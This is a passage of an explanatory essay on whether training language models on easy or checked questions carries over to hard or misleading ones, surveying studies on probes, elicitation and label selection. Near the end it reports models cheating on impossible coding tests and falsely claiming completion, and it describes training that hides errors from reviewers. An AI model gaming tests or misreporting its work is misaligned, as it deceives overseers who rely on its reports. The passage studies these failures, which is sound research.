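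The comparison is limited because a low-rank method has only the observed entries, while a language model has already trained on a lot of text before it gets any labels. The model may already be able to answer the hard questions, in which case a few easy labels could be enough to draw out that ability. In the mine example, no number of familiar checks could fill in the entries for the mines in the three towns.

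### Harder questions and misleading ones

Suppose the unchecked questions differ from the checked ones only in being harder. They require more steps or rarer facts, but the same rule produces the right answer. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the mix of questions changes while the relationship between question and answer does not. Given the recorded features of the questions, the labels are missing at random.

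Now suppose the answer that seems right to people is also wrong more often on the unchecked questions. It might be correct for 990 of 1,000 checked questions but only 600 of 1,000 unchecked ones. A model that learned to give the answer that seems right would then score 99% on the checked questions and 60% on the rest. Among questions with similar recorded features, the answer that seems right is less reliable where nobody has checked it, so the labels are missing not at random. The direct translator and the human simulator from the previous section differ on exactly these questions.

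If nobody can label any question of a certain kind, positivity fails, and the labels don't determine which rule is right. This holds even though, formally, the full text of a factual question fixes its true answer, so nothing beyond the text can affect which labels are missing.

Training can make the unchecked errors harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could happen if AI agents take over AI safety research. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. If training on the reviewers' approval removes those 80, the next review finds no errors, although 20 remain. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that if people cannot evaluate the results of a task, they cannot directly measure how well training on an easy substitute carries over to it.

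### The hopeful result of 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples often worked about as well as hard ones. They tested Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen-72B and Mixtral-8x7B. The questions came from four datasets: ARC (school science), the high school and college science questions in MMLU, StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that combines several facts) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems).

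The study used seven measures of difficulty. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the correct answer.

The researchers always tested on hard questions, and varied whether the model had trained on easy examples, hard examples or none. They then calculated

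supervision gap recovered = (Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

where each term is the accuracy after that kind of training. If accuracy is 50% without examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy training recovers 80% of the gap. The table gives the results for the largest Llama 2 model with eight or ten examples in its prompt.

| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
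|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% | ±36 points |
| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% | ±20 points |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

Only some of the ARC results are precise, and the margin of error for StrategyQA includes zero recovery. One difficulty is that the gap was sometimes small. On all of ARC, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 85.9% to 91.8%.

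When the researchers assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy examples usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard examples. Training on easy examples also gave higher accuracy on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Examples much easier than the test questions helped less. On college questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

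Hase and colleagues think easy examples draw out what the model learned in pretraining, whatever the difficulty of the question. Later experiments suggest that the labels may contribute little. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) put examples with random labels into prompts. On their datasets, which included GSM8K, this recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt without examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. A high recovery is therefore weak evidence that the easy labels taught a model to prefer true answers. Hase and colleagues also tried trivially simple questions in the same format and found that accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so the format is not the whole explanation either.

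The more basic limitation, which the 2024 paper acknowledges, is that people had reliable answers to all the test questions, so the result is evidence about harder questions but not about misleading ones.

### Larger gaps and unfamiliar forms

Even for questions that are only harder, later results were less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, using a formula from educational testing:

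P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. They split each of six datasets into ten groups, from easiest to hardest, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time. The models improved most on groups similar in difficulty to the one they were trained on. When the difference in difficulty was larger, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest group helped with neighboring groups, but the benefit shrank quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale.

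This finding conflicts less with the 2024 result than it appears to. Kordi and colleagues compared training on easy examples with no training, whereas the 2024 study also compared it with training on hard examples. If training on hard examples helps little, training on easy ones can match it and still help little. The studies also ranked difficulty differently, and Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty correlated weakly with difficulty for models. Human difficulty is the better predictor of which questions people will check, but it may be a poor measure of how far a model has to extrapolate.

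Difficulty may also matter less than whether the hard questions have a familiar form. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training only on small problems helped models with larger problems of the same form under nearly every training method. The benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedures appeared in a different form.

### Looking for truth inside a model

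*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a different experiment to study misleading features. Each method can use an easy set with labels, a hard set without labels, or both. The easy set consists of statements about which of two numbers is larger. The hard set comes from the task of interest, such as deciding whether a solution to a GSM8K problem is correct. The researchers score the methods on a separate part of the hard task, for which they have the true answers.

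Easy-to-hard methods use only the easy set, while unsupervised elicitation methods use only the hard set and are designed to find the model's own distinction between true and false without labels. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and some used the 70-billion version.

Some of the methods prompt the model with a claim and a question about it. The score is the difference between the model's log-probabilities for a positive and a negative answer. The prompt may also contain examples with random labels, correct labels (as an upper limit), or labels the model produced in an earlier round (called bootstrapping).

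The other methods are probes, which are directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each claim, the researchers record the activations once with "yes" at the end and once with "no". From each recording, they subtract the average across claims for that version. The probe's score is how far apart the two versions lie along its direction. With easy labels, ordinary supervised training finds the direction.

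Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, finds a direction without labels. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "yes" and "no" versions, it minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracks truth makes both terms small. But suppose the prompt mentions which answer a professor favors. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the professor supports the claim, and the reverse otherwise, has a loss of zero even if the professor is always wrong. The formula doesn't distinguish truth from any other feature that reverses between "yes" and "no".

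Principal component analysis (PCA), the other main unsupervised method, picks the direction along which the differences between the two versions vary most, which is by construction the most prominent feature. Easy labels can exclude a wrong feature only if it gives wrong answers on the easy set. No professor comments on the number comparisons, so those labels provide no reason to ignore a professor's opinion.

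### Prominent features, lopsided data and impossible questions

Canavan and colleagues designed three challenges. They made a feature other than truth prominent, gave the methods training data that were nearly all of one kind, and mixed in questions with no correct answer.

| Test | Result for most methods | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A professor backs one of two solutions at random | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points | |
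| One solution has extra punctuation | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points | |
| One solution is in a different tense | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points | |
| Political statements, asked whether they are factually correct | Labels matched political leaning better | Ensembles of PCA probes |
| Online comments, asked whether they are sexually explicit | Labels matched toxicity at least about as well | Bootstrapped prompts |
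| Computer commands, with 99% or 100% safe training data | AUC of 0.75 or less | Easy labels with the 70-billion model, 0.87 |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinions | About as confident about opinions as about mathematics | None |

The researchers suggest that adding the professor lowered accuracy the most because this feature is the most prominent for the model. This explanation fits how the probes work, but the researchers inferred prominence from the same drops in accuracy, so it needs an independent test. The results on political statements are more worrying than those with the added professor, because nobody planted the misleading feature. Most methods sorted the statements by politics even though the prompt clearly stated that the question was about factual correctness.

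CCS and PCA did much worse when all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct than when the set was balanced. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. This surprised the researchers because subtracting the averages should have removed most of the information about truth.

In the test with computer commands, some sequences downloaded and ran malware. The AUC measures how well a method ranks safe sequences above those. The probe with easy labels never trained on the commands, so it did not depend on their mix. Its AUC was 0.87 with the larger model and 0.67 with the smaller one, which is some evidence that scale helps. A shorter account of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), notes that unsupervised methods did poorly here even with balanced data, partly because they picked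 up features such as answer length.

For the political opinions, a good method would give scores halfway between those of right and wrong solutions. Let G be the scores for mathematics and P those for opinions. The researchers measured relative confidence as

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of G − mean of P)²]

This measure is 100% if every opinion gets the same score, midway between the scores of right and wrong solutions, and 50% if the opinions' scores have the same spread as the solutions' scores. No easy-to-hard or unsupervised method reached 60%, although some separated right from wrong solutions with an AUC above 0.8. Bootstrapped prompts ended up labeling all the liberal opinions as correct.

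### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. In the simplest version, each probe in turn gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 otherwise. The second was to use the easy labels, either by adding the error on the easy set to the CCS loss or by weighting the probes in the ensemble according to their AUC on the easy set. Under this weighting, a probe with an easy-set AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

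Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked factual correctness rather than politics on the political statements, but they failed on the online comments. A vote can make the results worse if most of the probes track the same misleading feature. Weighting by easy labels doesn't help if the misleading feature never appears in the easy set.

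The unsupervised probes did badly even with help from the true answers. A direction found without labels does not indicate which end means "true", so the researchers used those answers to choose the end with the higher AUC. But they did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Mixing mathematics with political opinions is also unrealistic, and some methods only learned to tell the two apart.

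### Evidence that almost settles a claim

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, May 2026), a study of fact verification, shows that easy training data can also remove an ability. In the study, a model reads a scientific claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. Training such a model requires examples of insufficient evidence, and the easiest way to get these is to make them artificially, for instance by replacing the evidence with a fixed phrase or pairing the claim with an unrelated passage. Real insufficient evidence is often about the right subject but leaves out the decisive fact.

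Qiu and colleagues trained the same model, DeBERTa, on different kinds of insufficient evidence while keeping the rest of the task the same. They tested it on 54 hard cases in which two annotators had confirmed that the evidence was insufficient.

| Insufficient evidence in training | Share of hard cases found |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 0% |
| Sentences from a predictable position | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6% |
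| Passages from a cited source that don't settle the claim | 67.9% |
| Near misses from a keyword search | 69.1% |
| Mixture of the three easy kinds | 17.8% |
| Mixture of the two hard kinds | 77.0% |
| Mixture of all five | 91.5% |

The model trained on the fixed phrase got a perfect score on test cases with the same phrase, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem. On the hard cases, it found none of the 54 and gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%. It had learned to recognize the phrase and treated any relevant passage as decisive.

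A larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B, found 96.3% of the hard cases before fine-tuning. It found 1.1% after fine-tuning on the fixed phrase and 90.0% after fine-tuning on the two hard kinds. The 96.3% somewhat overstates the model's original ability, because it chose "not enough information" for 45.3% of all test cases when that was correct for only 34.5%. Still, the drop to 1.1% occurred in each of five training runs.

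Fifty-four cases are enough to establish a difference this large, but too few to compare the two hard kinds of evidence. The fixed phrase is an extreme case, which the researchers chose because it makes a shortcut easy. Unrelated passages are closer to what a careless team might use, and they did little better.

### Weighing the two sides

The hopeful and discouraging results differ mainly in whether a wrong rule could do well on the easy set. In the 2024 experiments, easy and hard questions called for the same kind of answer, and no obvious shortcut worked on one but not the other. With the fixed phrase, a shortcut fitted the training labels perfectly, and with the professor, the shortcut appeared only in the hard set. Easy training data therefore seems a reasonable choice when there is good reason to think that the easy and hard questions differ only in difficulty, but researchers cannot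 tell this from the easy labels.

Several of the discouraging tests use traps that the researchers built, so they show that these methods can fail but not how often they would fail on real unchecked questions. The tests also use fairly small models, and the improvement from 0.67 to 0.87 with a larger Llama model suggests that some failures might disappear in larger models.

Evidence from stronger models is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite two developers' own tests with coding tasks that cannot be completed. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These more capable models still tended to produce an answer that looks acceptable when no correct one exists. The developers did not vary the difficulty of the training data in these tests, so the results don't show that easy labels caused the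 behavior.

### Which hard questions to label

If easy labels are not enough, a team with a limited budget has to choose some hard questions to label. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on different tenths of GSM8K. In this method, a model tries each question several times and learns from the attempts that succeed. They ranked the questions by how often the model answered correctly before training. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

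| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

The training method explains much of this. Each attempt gets an advantage, (reward − average reward) / standard deviation, with the average and standard deviation taken over all attempts at the same question. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model soon gets every attempt at the easiest questions right and stops learning from them.

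A random tenth of the questions achieved between 86% and 97% of the gain from the hardest tenth, so most of the benefit came from avoiding the easiest questions. Ranking the questions also required the correct answer to each one, which a team saving money on labels would not have. The evidence for transfer to much harder problems is weak. After training on the hardest tenth, the smallest model solved six of 15 competition problems within eight attempts, up from five.

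Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, choose questions before knowing the answers. They start with a substitute for labels, in which the model answers each question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct. This helps at first, but training on wrong majority answers makes them more common, and accuracy collapses.

To decide where a true label would help most, they compare the advantages under the majority answer with those under the correct one. Suppose five of eight attempts give 12, three give 15, and the correct answer is 15. With the majority answer as the label, each 12 has an advantage of 0.77 and each 15 has −1.29. The correct label reverses the signs, so training on the majority answer pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. The distance between the two lists of advantages is 5.66. It would be 2.83 if none of the attempts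 were correct, because the true advantages would all be zero, and it would be zero if the majority were right.

This distance depends on the correct answer, so the researchers train small classifiers to predict it from the model's activations and the spread and lengths of its answers. The method obtains true labels for 20% of the questions, keeps majority answers that look reliable and drops the rest. It consistently did better than training on majority answers alone and closed much of the gap to training with every true label. Choosing the same number of questions at random did not prevent the collapse.

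The classifiers learn from labels that the method collects for questions that already look unreliable. Confident mistakes could therefore stay unlabeled, just as a harmful case could when a hotline worker dismissed the report. Wang and colleagues could look for these mistakes by setting aside part of the labeling budget for a random audit.

A selection rule can also fail on a new set of questions. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, predicted whether a model's correct answer to a mathematics problem would survive changes to the problem. On 34 labeled cases from competition problems, correct answers to easier problems were more likely to survive, with an AUC of 0.88. On another collection the same rule had an AUC of 0.35, so correct answers to harder problems were more likely to survive. One type of rewriting, used more often on easy problems in the second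 collection, may account for the reversal.

Testing any of these methods requires hard questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts cannot, with non-experts as the checkers and experts providing the correct judgments. Another option is research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, because their outcomes are known but are not in that data. Either would let researchers measure what happens when the checkers are wrong, at least for questions that some expert has already answered.
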